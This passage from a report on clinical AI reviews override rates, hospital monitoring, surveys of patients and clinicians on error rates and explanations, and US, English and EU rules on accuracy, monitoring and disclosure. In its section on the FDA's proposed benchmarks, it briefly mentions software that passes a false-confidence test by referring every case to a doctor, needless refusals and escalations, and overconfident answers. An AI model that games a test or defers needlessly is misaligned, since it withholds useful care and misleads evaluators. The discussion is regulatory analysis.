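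The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weak. Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for randomised trials in which doctors alternate between working with and without the software. In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may simply shift their attention to other parts of the task, which is safe only if they can still cope when the software fails. They recommend measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice without it. Hospitals that rely on doctors to catch a model's mistakes have good reason to do both, whatever caused the Polish result.

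### Alerts that clinicians override

Logs can show how often clinicians reject a model's advice, and the rates vary widely. Van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of older, rule-based drug warnings. Henry and colleagues reported in 2022 that clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts from TREWS, a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins, and confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated. In Nairobi, clinicians ignored about 23% of AI Consult's red alerts, while nurses in San Diego did not respond to 5.9% of COMPOSER's alerts.

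A high override rate can be appropriate. Only 11.7% of the Bayesian Health device's flags were correct, so a clinician who was always right would dismiss about 88% of them. The share of correct alerts that clinicians dismiss matters more, but measuring it requires following up the patients. A sudden change in the override rate is easier to use as a warning sign. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists frequent overrides among the practical signs that a model needs checking, along with excessive alerts and poor results in some groups of patients.

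Comparing patients whose alerts clinicians acted on with the rest can mislead, because clinicians choose which alerts to act on. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on TREWS alerts within three hours than when alerts went unaddressed. But clinicians may have responded fastest to straightforward infections and more slowly to patients with several serious illnesses, who were more likely to die anyway.

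### How many hospitals check

In a 2023 survey of US hospitals that Nong and colleagues analysed in 2025, 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% said they had evaluated models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had checked them for bias. Only about 40% of all the hospitals therefore reported both using models and testing their accuracy locally. Hospitals that tested a model only once, before launch, would not detect later drift.

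Ongoing monitoring seems to be rarer. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) concludes that most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite a study in which makers had planned surveillance after deployment for only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA.

According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, most health systems don't yet have the staff or funds for comprehensive monitoring. Another obstacle is that nobody is clearly responsible for it, a problem described in the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. Some organisations now make three people jointly responsible for each model: a clinician who knows how staff use it, a data scientist who can interpret its performance, and an IT specialist who runs it.

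## Surveys of patients and clinicians

A hospital that monitors a model still has to decide how many errors to tolerate and what to tell staff and patients about it. Researchers have asked both groups what they want, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked.

### Acceptable error rates

*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey of radiology staff at a Copenhagen hospital, carried out after the hospital's new software for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis from X-rays got its first patient wrong. At a morning conference, 44 people stated how often radiologists and reporting radiographers "may" make mistakes when reporting on the condition, and then how often AI models may. On average, they accepted an error rate of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI.

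The respondents were employees, including secretaries, not patients. They all answered the question about humans first, which may have prompted them to set a different figure for AI. The researchers also excluded a 45th person, who would accept 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that answer would narrow the gap from 4.5 to about 3.3 percentage points and probably make it statistically insignificant.

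In an earlier test against experts, neither human readers nor the software would have met the 6.8% limit. The readers were wrong about knee osteoarthritis in 10% to 14% of cases, and the software was wrong in 13%. A hospital that enforced the limit only for AI would have rejected the software and kept readers who made about as many errors.

The best recent evidence comes from *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), a postal survey sent to 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden in spring 2025. About 225 physicians and 155 members of the public replied. They considered three tasks: assessing chest pain, assessing a sore throat and detecting a heart attack on a heart tracing. Respondents read how well humans perform each task, then stated how many patients an AI could acceptably miss or refer needlessly. Both groups wanted AI to be more accurate than humans in all three tasks. According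 to the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, many members of the public wanted no missed cases of chest pain, while physicians accepted a small margin of error.

The Swedish respondents were shown the human error rate, so they knew that doctors make mistakes. But seeing that figure may have led them to treat it as a minimum to beat. A model can guarantee no missed cases only by referring everyone with chest pain, which would overwhelm emergency departments.

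Specialists also set high standards. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, from 2021, 64.1% wanted screening software to be better than the average specialist, and 80.1% wanted the same of software that supports a specialist's diagnosis. The stricter standard for diagnostic support is odd, because a specialist would check the software's output. Perhaps they saw no use for advice from software no better than themselves, although equally good software that makes different mistakes can still catch some of theirs. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% of Australian dermatologists said that AI must match the best-performing dermatologist. Mental health clinicians in *AI for mental health* favoured a threshold of 80% accuracy, which the paper describes as an intuitive benchmark rather than a rigorous requirement. Of those surveyed,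 44.4% had no formal training in AI.

Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* said they would forgive a radiologist's mistake more readily than an AI's because humans make mistakes, whereas most expected technology in healthcare to work without them. Two gave the stronger reason that a model's errors are systematic.

Some patients seem to hold AI and humans to the same standard. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease*, people with this eye condition ranked different ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. They cared much more about the error rate and having a second check than about whether a human or an AI read the test, and they hardly cared whether the checker was human. People may show less hostility to AI when they rank whole arrangements than when they are asked about humans and machines separately,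 which invites them to treat the two differently.

Some patients would not accept AI working alone, however accurate it was. In *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, 52% of patients would accept AI that outperformed radiologists, but only 15% would let a highly certain AI diagnose alone. In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, two-thirds of breast-clinic patients opposed AI as the only reader of their mammogram. In most instances, patients preferred to involve a radiologist even if the AI was more accurate.

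### Explanations against accuracy

When asked directly, people usually say AI should be explainable. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, asked representative samples in the US and UK about 20 medical and non-medical uses of AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents in both countries rated the importance of being able to understand the AI at 3.7 on average.

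The researchers then made people choose between accuracy and explainability. In one study, 1,344 Americans moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. On average they favoured accuracy, and more strongly when the stakes were high. However, the AI at the explainable end of the slider was never accurate, and few people would want that. The instructions also defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which the researchers admit may have made it more appealing. Only one of the five situations, allocating vaccines, was medical.

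*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, that considered more realistic choices. The 36 members of the public spent five days hearing experts and debating. They chose between a fully explained system that was less accurate than human experts, a partly explained one that matched them, and an unexplained one that beat them. Most chose the unexplained system for diagnosing strokes (86%) and for matching donated kidneys to patients (92%), but far fewer chose it for recruitment (25%) or criminal justice (22%). Part of that difference may come from the witnesses, who included a patient waiting for a kidney but nobody in a similar position for the two non-medical cases.

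One juror compared being matched with a kidney to winning the lottery, saying "you just need to know that you won". A patient who is repeatedly not matched might want an explanation.

Choice experiments seem to contradict the juries. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, showed 1,027 Danes a series of 12 choices, each between three hospital AI systems that differed in six features. From the choices, statisticians estimate a utility, or attractiveness score, for each version of a feature. The importance of a feature is then

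importance = (its highest utility − its lowest utility) / (the sum of these differences for all features)

A doctor's responsibility for the final decision had an importance of 46.8%, compared with 27.3% for explanation, 14.8% for testing for discrimination and only 6.6% for performance. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the questionnaire for 596 people in Singapore. Responsibility again came first, at 31.5%, followed by explanation at 27.7%, while performance was at about 9%.

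But in both experiments, every system was at least as good as a doctor. In the Danish data, the utility of performance ranged from −0.319 for "equally good" to 0.267 for "significantly better". If that experiment had included a system worse than a doctor, and people had disliked it about as much as making the AI responsible (a utility of −2), performance would have had an importance of about 24%, ahead of explanation at 20%. The features also varied independently, so people could often choose a system that was both accurate and explainable.

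Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, did include poor systems. They asked 3,000 US adults to choose between pairs of visits in which an AI would diagnose a rash from a photograph. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that people would choose a visit:

| Change | Percentage points |
|---|---|
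| AI as good as a general practitioner, instead of worse | +19.1 |
| AI better than a specialist, instead of as good as a general practitioner | +13.4 |
| A clinician present | +18.4 |
| Training data that represent the US population, instead of no information | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | +7.8 |

Over the full range, performance mattered most, at 32.5 points. But once the AI was as good as a general practitioner, further improvement mattered less than having a clinician present. The American and Danish results are therefore compatible, since people may want a minimum level of accuracy first and, above that level, care more about a doctor's involvement. The American experiment did not include explanations, so it can't show how they would rank.

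*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of this kind. Effectiveness, which includes accuracy, was the most important feature in 17 of 30 uses of AI. Responsibility came first only in the Danish and Singaporean studies, which used nearly the same questionnaire. Explanation came first in one South African study, which did not include effectiveness among the features.

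The evidence that patients value explanation is stronger in dermatology. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites surveys by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which dermatology patients gave explanation an importance of 26.6%, compared with 20.6% for diagnostic accuracy. Of these patients, 41.6% would not rely on an AI if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached a decision. Patients do care about explanations, then, but many seem willing to give them up when the gain in accuracy is clear and the illness is serious.

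### What clinicians ask to be told

Clinicians mostly ask for disclosure. Australian dermatologists rated these as essential or highly important for trusting AI:

| Information | Share of dermatologists |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and other performance measures | 91% |
| Limitations | 90.2% |
| Datasets and populations | 82% |
| Intended purpose | 81.2% |
| Benefits | 77.9% |

Such ratings are a poor guide to priorities because respondents can call everything essential without having to choose. However, only 27% of the mental health clinicians rated exact details of a model's accuracy as very important, perhaps because few knew how to use them.

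Physicians interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* wanted error rates, false positives, evidence of clinical validation and details of the training data. They also worried about false certainty, and one radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know." A model that can abstain might solve that problem, but publishing an average error rate would not.

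Many clinicians want explanations too. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, though the survey did not measure how much accuracy they would give up for it. Physicians may have more reason than patients to want explanations, because they often have to answer for the decision. But the experiments described earlier give little reason to think that explanations reliably help physicians catch errors.

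### Whether patients want to know that AI was used

Most patients want to know about the use of AI in their care. In *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, 74.1% of 518 participants thought that consent was necessary before AI interpreted a mammogram. Among 171 children and young people in *How I would like AI used for my imaging*, 71.3% wanted to know, when they got their results, how accurate the AI was. *From Assistance to Autonomy* cites experiments in which patients reacted badly when nobody disclosed the use of AI.

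Telling patients whether AI or a radiologist read their mammogram would also let them ask for the other to review an abnormal result. Among mammography patients who answered both questions, 88.9% would want a radiologist to review an abnormal result from AI before they booked further tests, while 51.3% would want AI to review an abnormal result from a radiologist.

Asking patients for consent to the use of software goes further than telling them about it, because it implies that they can refuse. A screening programme that has replaced its second readers with software may have no human alternative to offer patients who refuse.

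Disclosure may not influence patients as its advocates expect. In the US experiment, people were no less likely to choose an AI trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy patients than one whose training data was not described. They may have assumed the worst when told nothing, or not realised why the data mattered. Either way, makers would gain from disclosing that their data was representative and apparently lose little from disclosing that it was skewed.

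### Hypothetical choices and changing attitudes

People may not do what they say in a survey. In Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, 802 Australians chose between hypothetical screening programmes. On average, they would let software handle very-low-risk mammograms without a human reader only if results came 21 days sooner. No programme could offer that, because the usual wait is two weeks. The average also combines very different views, as 40% put accuracy above all else and 42% were strongly against AI.

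Pearce and colleagues estimate that ignoring such preferences could reduce participation by up to 22%. Yet hardly any women declined to take part in the MASAI trial. The comparison isn't exact, because a radiologist still read every mammogram in that trial and women were included unless they opted out. But it suggests that surveys can overestimate how many people would stay away. Only 21% of the Australians were fully aware that two radiologists normally read each mammogram.

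Clinicians' views on which errors are acceptable can change after they use a model. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* describes an NHS trial of chest X-ray software. Before the trial, radiologists and radiographers expected to tolerate some false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. After using the software, few found the number of false alarms acceptable. Accuracy requirements that clinicians state before using a model are therefore a weak basis for a permanent standard.

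Public opinion can also become less favourable as use spreads. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that 42% of US adults were open to AI in healthcare, down from 52% in 2024, although 51% had relied on it for an important health decision without consulting a professional. According to HealthDay's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026), the 2026 survey covered 1,007 people and had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

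Familiarity might increase support in some groups. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 79.7% of self-described AI experts felt positive about hospitals and clinics that use AI to help with diagnosis, compared with 46.2% of people who knew nothing about it. But people who already like AI are probably more likely to learn about it.

### How much weight public preference should carry

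Ploug and colleagues give two reasons to take these preferences into account: respecting autonomy means letting people protect their own interests, and democratic governments should represent the people they govern. Preferences also matter in practice, because a more accurate service can do less good if people avoid it. Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and it finds 5 cancers per 1,000, or 500 in all. If AI raises the rate to 5.5 per 1,000 but attendance falls by 22%, screening finds only 429.

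The main argument against demanding near-perfect software is that it may leave patients with no specialist nearby without any diagnosis, even though patients with a good local hospital lose little. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that AI need not always meet a stricter standard than humans if it performs reasonably well and relieves understaffed departments. van der Veer and colleagues argue that an automatic right to an explanation may go against citizens' preferences and interests where it would make decisions less accurate.

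The public's view should count most on questions of value, such as how many needless referrals are worth accepting to avoid one missed heart attack, or whether a doctor must remain responsible. It should count less in setting a single permitted error rate, which also depends on how common the illness is and what care patients would otherwise get. Juries that hear evidence are a better guide to those values than quick polls, though 36 people are too few to settle national policy. The wishes of a large majority are reason enough to tell patients that AI was used, because telling them takes little effort and rarely makes care less accurate.

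## What regulators require on accuracy and monitoring

The FDA has never set a general requirement that AI make fewer errors than doctors, although many people surveyed say it should. The agency judged an early autonomous system against goals set before a trial, and it compares most devices with an earlier product. In 2026 it asked the public whether generative AI should instead have to match clinicians.

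### Goals fixed before the trial

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system to screen for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in a year.

The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. For 819 of them, the researchers could compare the software's answer with a diagnosis that expert readers had made from more detailed images:

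| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Referred | 173 | 65 |
| Not referred | 25 | 556 |

In the trial, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%, above the minimum goals of 75% and 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity started at about 82%, also well above the minimum. The trial's published report also lists higher targets of 85% and 82.5%. The results exceeded those too, but the true sensitivity could still be below 85%. A requirement of "85% sensitivity" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the estimate or the lower bound of its confidence interval must reach 85%.

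The designers justified the goals by citing studies in which ophthalmologists caught at most 73% of cases. The FDA noted in 2018 that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. If the other half all saw doctors who caught 73% of cases, yearly examinations would find about 37% of all cases. A test that finds 87% of cases among people who are at the clinic anyway could help. There is less reason to use it in place of visits to an eye doctor, who can also find glaucoma and other diseases that IDx-DR is not designed to detect.

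### Comparison with an earlier product

Few makers have had to meet such goals. According to an American Hospital Association figure in the trade magazine 24x7, more than 96% of AI-enabled devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. IDx-DR had no predecessor, so it went through a separate route for new kinds of device. Makers of later eye-screening software could compare their products with it.

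This route spares makers from proving again what an earlier product has already shown. But the standard depends on which product came first, and small losses can add up. If reviewers accepted each new product with a sensitivity 3 percentage points below its predecessor's, the third successor to a device with 87% sensitivity would have only 78%. The FDA can also clear a device that misses a goal, as it did with the Bayesian Health sepsis device. It rarely asks for proof that patients do better, which is one reason so few devices have outcome trials.

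The hospital association has a different complaint, that 510(k) limits how many uses a maker can seek approval for at one time. A language model fits poorly within that limit because it can answer questions about almost any disease. A maker can fit the process by restricting what the model does. For example, the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc in December 2025, and Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it as a conversational system wrapped around a fixed protocol. A clinician supervises it.

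### The 2026 discussion paper and its legal status

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper covers devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or other content instead of choosing from a fixed list of outputs.

The paper is neither final nor draft guidance, so a company that followed every suggestion in it could still fail to get its device cleared. The FDA states that it proposes no policy change and does not specify what evidence manufacturers should submit. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

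Rules may take years to appear. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but did not issue the main guidance documents until years later. Meanwhile, the agency made policy through individual decisions. In 2020, for example, it began accepting predetermined change control plans, which describe in advance how a maker may update a device without a new application. Congress authorised these plans later.

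### Grading risk on two axes

The paper suggests grading each function of a device in two ways. One axis measures how independently the software acts, in four steps:

- It gives information without pointing to a particular action, as a cardiovascular risk score does.
- It directs someone to act, for instance by urging a patient to seek emergency care.
- It acts under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts entirely on its own.

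The other axis measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. According to Innolitics, advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department ranks high, although both are only advice. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat would rank below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

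Makers could not lower a device's rank by adding "talk to your doctor" to its advice. The rank might rise if the user is a generalist rather than a specialist, or a patient, who usually can't check the answer. The law firm WSGR adds that software that only processes a signal or takes a measurement can still be risky if nobody can tell when its output is wrong. The paper also counts harm from overstating urgency as well as understating it, so a chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would not be safe.

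The grid is a sensible guide to how much evidence a device needs, but it can't show how accurate the device must be. In decision theory, the required accuracy also depends on the benefit of a correct output, how common the illness is and what would happen without the device. Two devices at the same place on the grid could need very different sensitivities if one screens for a common disease and the other for a rare one. Covington also notes that the paper does not match areas of the grid to levels of evidence, or to the three risk classes in existing US device law.

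### Benchmarks, then clinical confirmation

The FDA compares its proposed testing to the way doctors qualify without being tested on every case they might meet. Testing every case is impossible for software that accepts any question. Makers would first run benchmarks, large sets of standard tests that involve no patients. These would cover safety, clinical skill and whether performance holds up across different patients and wordings of a question. Software that carries out tasks in several steps would face additional tests, including whether it stops for human approval before an irreversible action.

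Makers would have to test the finished product, not just the language model inside it. This is the right choice because instructions, search tools and safeguards can all change the answers. The graders, whether people or another language model, would have to be independent of both the device's maker and the language model's developer. The paper also warns that a model's training data may have included public benchmarks.

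One of the proposed safety tests covers calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians. False confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. The test addresses a real weakness of language models, which often answer medical questions even when allowed to abstain. A maker could pass a test of false confidence alone by having its software refer every case to a doctor, but other parts of the proposal also count needless refusals and escalations as failures.

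The paper sets no pass mark for any of this. A useful one would specify at least the share of cases the software refers to a clinician and the error rate among the rest. Software that refers 40% of cases and gets 1% of the others wrong might suit a well-staffed hospital but be of little use in a clinic without a doctor. Regulators would also need the error rate among patients with dangerous conditions, because a low overall rate can hide a high rate in that group.

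Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, criticizes the paper more broadly for not discussing how to write design requirements for software whose answers vary. Makers are supposed to derive a device's pass marks from those requirements, and she thinks the paper should have covered this before discussing risk and testing.

After the benchmarks would come clinical confirmation, which could take five forms, from least to most demanding:

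1. The maker runs the device on stored data from real patients.
2. The device runs silently during care, and nobody treating the patient sees its outputs.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the device's answers on real cases.
5. Researchers run a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

The FDA suggests that not every device would need the last form. That is reasonable for low-risk advice, but the first two forms cannot show how clinicians respond to the output. In Nairobi, for example, clinicians often failed to follow good advice. A device whose benefit depends on a clinician's response therefore needs a test in which clinicians see its outputs.

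### Which clinician to compare with

In the paper, the FDA writes that the performance of many devices "might be compared to that of a panel of qualified clinicians" or of "a median clinician in practice" (quoted in Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). According to WSGR, the FDA also asks whether devices should sometimes be compared with the care patients would get without them, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all.

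The choice can decide the result. Take an invented device that diagnoses 78 of 100 patients correctly:

| Comparator | Correct diagnoses | Is the device at least as good? |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of clinicians | 85 | No |
| Median clinician | 70 | Yes |
| Care without the device | 50 | Yes |

Matching the median clinician is a modest standard. In Microsoft's simulated emergency cases, physicians were right 47% of the time, so software that was right only half the time might have met it. Half of all clinicians are at least as good as the median, and their patients could get worse care if software that only met this standard replaced them.

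When a question has no single correct answer, a panel's consensus may be the standard, so every disagreement with the panel would count against a device, even when the device was right. This matters more as models become better than clinicians at diagnosis.

Decision theory favours comparing a device with the care patients would otherwise receive. That would be a specialist's care if the software takes over a specialist's work, but in a remote clinic it may be care from a nurse with a reference book. A device's authorisation would therefore have to specify where it may be used. WSGR reports that the paper also considers judging the clinician and the device together.

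Digital Health Insights also raises the question of whether it is fair to require software to be right the first time, when doctors often revise a list of possible diagnoses as results come in. A test like Microsoft's, in which software can order investigations and revise its diagnosis, would be closer to clinical practice, provided the test also counted the cost and harm of the extra investigations.

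### Existing duties to monitor

US law mainly requires device makers to report harm after it happens. They must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either, normally within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the maker. The law doesn't generally require anyone to keep measuring a device's accuracy, although the FDA can require it for particular devices. Lenz explains that the quality rules require new verification when a maker changes the design, but drift can make a model worse without any design change.

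EU law goes further by requiring makers to actively collect data on how a device performs throughout its life and, for higher-risk devices, to update a safety report at least once a year. Great Britain introduced its own stricter monitoring duties in June 2025. Makers still have considerable freedom to choose what to measure under these rules, so a company could comply without ever estimating how often its model misses a disease.

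On September 30, 2025, before the discussion paper, the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use, including which data to collect and what should trigger a reassessment, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Like the discussion paper, the request was not guidance.

### Trading evidence before sale for monitoring after it

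The most disputed passage in the 2026 paper concerns "whether it is appropriate to accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring. The device maker might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for drift. It might also have to repeat the benchmarks whenever a supplier updates the underlying language model, since the supplier can do so without the device maker's involvement.

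Innolitics argues strongly for requiring less study before launch in exchange for more monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Monitoring continues as the software and patients change, so it can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics makes money by helping companies get devices cleared, so it has an interest in a lighter process, but its point about testing a single version is sound. The main trial of AI-supported breast screening tested software that already had a newer version when the results appeared.

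Patients are exposed to a device's errors while evidence about its accuracy accumulates. Suppose a hospital uses a device on 100,000 patients a year and clinicians review 50 random outputs a month. To rule out a serious error rate of 1%, they must check at least 300 outputs, which takes six months. By then the device has handled 50,000 patients, and if the rate is 1%, about 500 of them have received a seriously wrong output. The hospital could instead collect the 300 cases before launch by running the device silently, so that its outputs don't affect care.

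The trade therefore makes most sense where errors are found quickly and do little lasting harm, or where patients would otherwise get no care. It makes little sense for software that decides on its own whether chest pain is an emergency. It also depends on the FDA's willingness to withdraw a device when monitoring reveals problems, and possibly on new legislation, since Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may require powers the agency lacks. She also says earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data.

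The agency is already trying something similar on a small scale. Its TEMPO pilot exempts companies from the usual authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice.

### What commenters asked for

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) describes hundreds of comments from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. RAPS's *GenAI* puts the total above 500.

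According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), physician and hospital groups mostly argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools and should be responsible for their safety and performance. The AMA calls for oversight in proportion to risk. Businesses also support this principle, so the disagreement is over how to apply it.

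The providers are right that a small clinic cannot test a language model properly. But if the duty to monitor fell only on makers, they usually couldn't compare outputs with what happened to the patients, because hospitals hold those records. It would make more sense to require makers to do and pay for the analysis, and hospitals to supply the data.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is mainly worried about unpredictable rules. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two reviewers could place the same device differently. It also opposes sharp boundaries between categories. If a small difference in wording could move a device into a much stricter category, companies would design devices to avoid that category rather than to address the risk. This is a fair criticism of any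 grid, and a reason to increase the required evidence gradually.

The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which suggests that software has a general ability like a doctor's. It would rather test specific tasks, such as gathering a patient's history or recognising when someone needs urgent care, and identify where the system is unreliable. The evidence supports the Chamber's view, since language models can do well on one medical topic and badly on another, and a single competency score would hide that difference.

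Its third objection is less convincing. The Chamber does not want the FDA to presume that software for patients is riskier than software for clinicians, and it contrasts a tool that prepares someone for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The consequences axis would already account for that difference. If two tools recommend the same change of medication, the one whose output goes to a clinician before the patient is usually safer, even though clinicians miss many errors.

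Device makers' groups had argued for light rules in earlier consultations. AdvaMed said the FDA's existing powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways, according to *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025). MedTech Dive reported that MDMA, another makers' group, told the FDA that "locked" models, which do not change by themselves, may need no monitoring after sale. That argument does not account for drift, which may affect locked models more than adaptive ones.

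### Staged approval in Utah and England

US states regulate who may practise medicine, and Utah has used that power to test software that renews prescriptions without a doctor. Its pilot with the company Doctronic began in January 2026. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions but excludes opioid painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder. The software asks the patient questions and either renews the prescription or passes the case to a physician.

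Utah required physicians to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software could handle that class alone. This helps guard against common faults, but 250 cases are too few to reveal much about rare ones. Even if physicians found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%. If the software wrongly renewed one prescription in 1,000, there would be only a 22% chance that the 250 included such an error.

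Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans matched physicians' in all but four of 500 urgent care cases (99.2%). This is weak evidence of how well the system handles prescription renewals. Renewing a drug is in some ways easier, because a doctor has already chosen it. But the patient may since have become pregnant or developed kidney failure, for example, and may not mention it. Comparing the system with physicians would not reveal an error caused by such an omission if the physicians relied on the same answers from the patient.

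The pilot has drawn opposition from organised medicine. After the AMA's annual meeting, the *Salt Lake Tribune* published an article about the pilot by John Whyte, the association's chief executive. Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* quotes his argument that physicians must trust that such systems "have been rigorously evaluated" before they enter patient care. Utah could answer part of that objection by having physicians continue to review a random sample of renewals after the first 250, and by publishing how many they would have refused.

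England has allowed an autonomous system into care for a limited period. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, assesses photographs of suspicious skin lesions and can rule out cancer without a dermatologist looking at them. In 2025 NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments and devices to use, recommended letting hospitals use DERM for three years while they collected more evidence, including on how well it works for people with darker skin. Continued use after that depends on the evidence. By contrast, the software in Utah can operate without review after a set number of checked cases, and a 510(k) clearance in the United States has no expiry date.

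## What regulators require makers to disclose

A detailed disclosure rule for clinical models from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) will end on December 28, 2026, after just under two years. ONC is the part of the US health department that sets standards for certified health-record software. The FDA's rules will remain after the repeal, but they cover only some of the same tools. The EU has passed broader requirements, which makers of medical devices do not have to meet yet.

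### Thirty-one facts about each tool

Since January 2025, developers of certified health-record software have had to make 31 facts available about each predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. People call this list a model card or a nutrition label. Certification is voluntary, but almost every acute-care hospital outside the federal system and roughly three in four office-based doctors use certified software, according to a federal report cited by the California Department of Justice (2026).

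The rule covered a wide range of tools. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), it applied to technology that supports decisions using relationships learned from training or example data, which takes in a simple regression as well as a neural network. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post addressed to hospitals, gives examples of the 31 facts. The right-hand column here suggests a use for each:

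| Fact on the card | What a hospital could do with it |
|---|---|
| Who built the tool and who paid for it | Look for conflicts of interest |
| Intended use and patients | Keep a tool for adults off the children's ward |
| Known risks and limits | Tell staff when to distrust the output |
| The data the tool learned from | Compare those patients with its own |
| How the developer validated the tool, and how well it performs | Judge whether the accuracy is likely to carry over |
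| Plans for maintenance and monitoring | Find out who will look for drift |

The rule required developers to disclose their tests but not to run any. A developer with no results from outside hospitals could say that the information was unavailable. The repeal also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their tools.

### The government's reasons

ASTP/ONC (2025), the same office under an earlier name, proposed the repeal in December 2025, citing a presidential order to remove barriers to AI. It also said that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the cards, and that the expected benefits had not appeared. Other companies that sold similar AI did not have to produce cards, and the office could not require them to. Developers also said the work was holding back innovation.

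When the office adopted the rule, it forecast savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from sepsis prediction alone, because hospitals that could compare models would choose more sensitive ones. It now says it has found no evidence of this.

ONC published its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on October 28. According to Nonalgorithmic, the office argued in it that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare.

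The health department expects the final rule to save $108.1 million a year. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports a total saving of $1.55 billion, roughly the present value of that yearly saving if it continues forever, at a 7% discount rate (108.1 / 0.07 ≈ 1,544). The rule also removes or revises many requirements unrelated to AI, so $1.55 billion is not the cost of the model cards alone.

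### Who the cards were for

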